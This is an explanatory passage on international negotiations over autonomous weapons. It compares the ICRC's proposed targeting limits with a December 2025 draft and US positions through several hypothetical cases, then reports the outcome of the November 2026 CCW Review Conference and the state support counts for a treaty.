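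Suppose an enemy soldier is guarding a remote military post, and an autonomous weapon can recognise people in uniform. A sniper could lawfully shoot him. The ICRC would still forbid the autonomous attack, even if the nearest civilian were 50 km away, because the weapon might miss that he was wounded or had put his hands up. A drone pilot who could see him clearly would be allowed to attack. The ban would therefore restrict an army most when jamming has cut the pilot's link to the drone.

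The soldier would have less protection if he stood next to an armoured vehicle. A weapon whose target profile represents a vehicle could attack this one and kill him too. The proposal stops a machine from selecting him as a target, but he could still die in an attack that no person specifically approved.

Suppose an enemy radar stands beside a school. The radar is military by nature, so the ICRC would allow an autonomous weapon to search for it. Whether the attack is lawful depends on the harm expected at the school, and therefore on the time of day. A munition that starts a nine-hour patrol at 1 a.m. will still be searching when the children arrive at 8 a.m. A six-hour limit would end the search at 7 a.m. If the radar is on a lorry, officers won't know before launch whether it will stop near a school. They would have to keep the munition away from every school in the area, or use a weapon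 that lets them see the target before striking.

The table compares the December draft, the ICRC's proposal and the three measures the United States considers always necessary. It also includes the case of a farmhouse where the enemy has set up a command post.

| Target of an autonomous weapon | December 2025 draft | ICRC's proposal | The three American measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier at a remote post | Advises against it, by recommending military objects only | Forbids it | Allow it after an assessment of the expected effects |
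| Radar beside a school | Allows it only if people can anticipate and limit the effects, and the attack is lawful | The same, with compulsory limits on area, time and scale | Require an assessment and steps to limit civilian harm |
| Farmhouse used as a command post | Unclear, because "military objects" might include it | Forbids it, because the house is military only by use | Allow it if the assessment supports it |

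The ICRC's additions make the most difference for the soldier and the farmhouse, where a fixed rule replaces the commander's assessment. They make less difference for the radar because the proposal gives no figures for how long or how widely a weapon may search, so two careful commanders could set different limits and both believe they had complied. The proposal therefore combines a fixed rule about what a machine may target with a standard for how people must control the attack.

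The December draft was closer to this proposal than later versions were. By August the ICRC was complaining that the restriction on objects had disappeared and that the text did not ban targeting people. The ICRC still urged states to adopt the text and begin negotiations, because it thought they could add the missing limits later.

### The November Review Conference

The experts could only make recommendations, so the decision about a treaty passed to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026. Seven states had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that his version still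 aimed at a "draft protocol". The term mattered because the convention's protocols bind the states that join them.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law is enough. Members instead gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They will decide after the drafting is finished whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

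The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome of the Geneva talks a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, described it as the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The new mandate goes further than the last one, which asked only for "elements" of an instrument. But governments that oppose a treaty can take part in the drafting without accepting that the instrument will bind anyone.

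Support for a treaty seems to have grown, although the published counts measure different things. In September 2025, 42 states jointly supported moving to negotiations. By August 2026, more than 70 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them members of the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). During the Review Conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. A state that is open to talks may still reject a ban on weapons that target people, so the figure doesn't show how many would accept the ICRC's proposal.

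Under the consensus rule, a single member can block a protocol that a large majority supports. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did with mines, and it could include the ban on targeting people. The United States and Russia would probably stay out, at least at first. If supporters remain in the CCW, both powers will help write the text, and either can refuse to make it binding in 2028.
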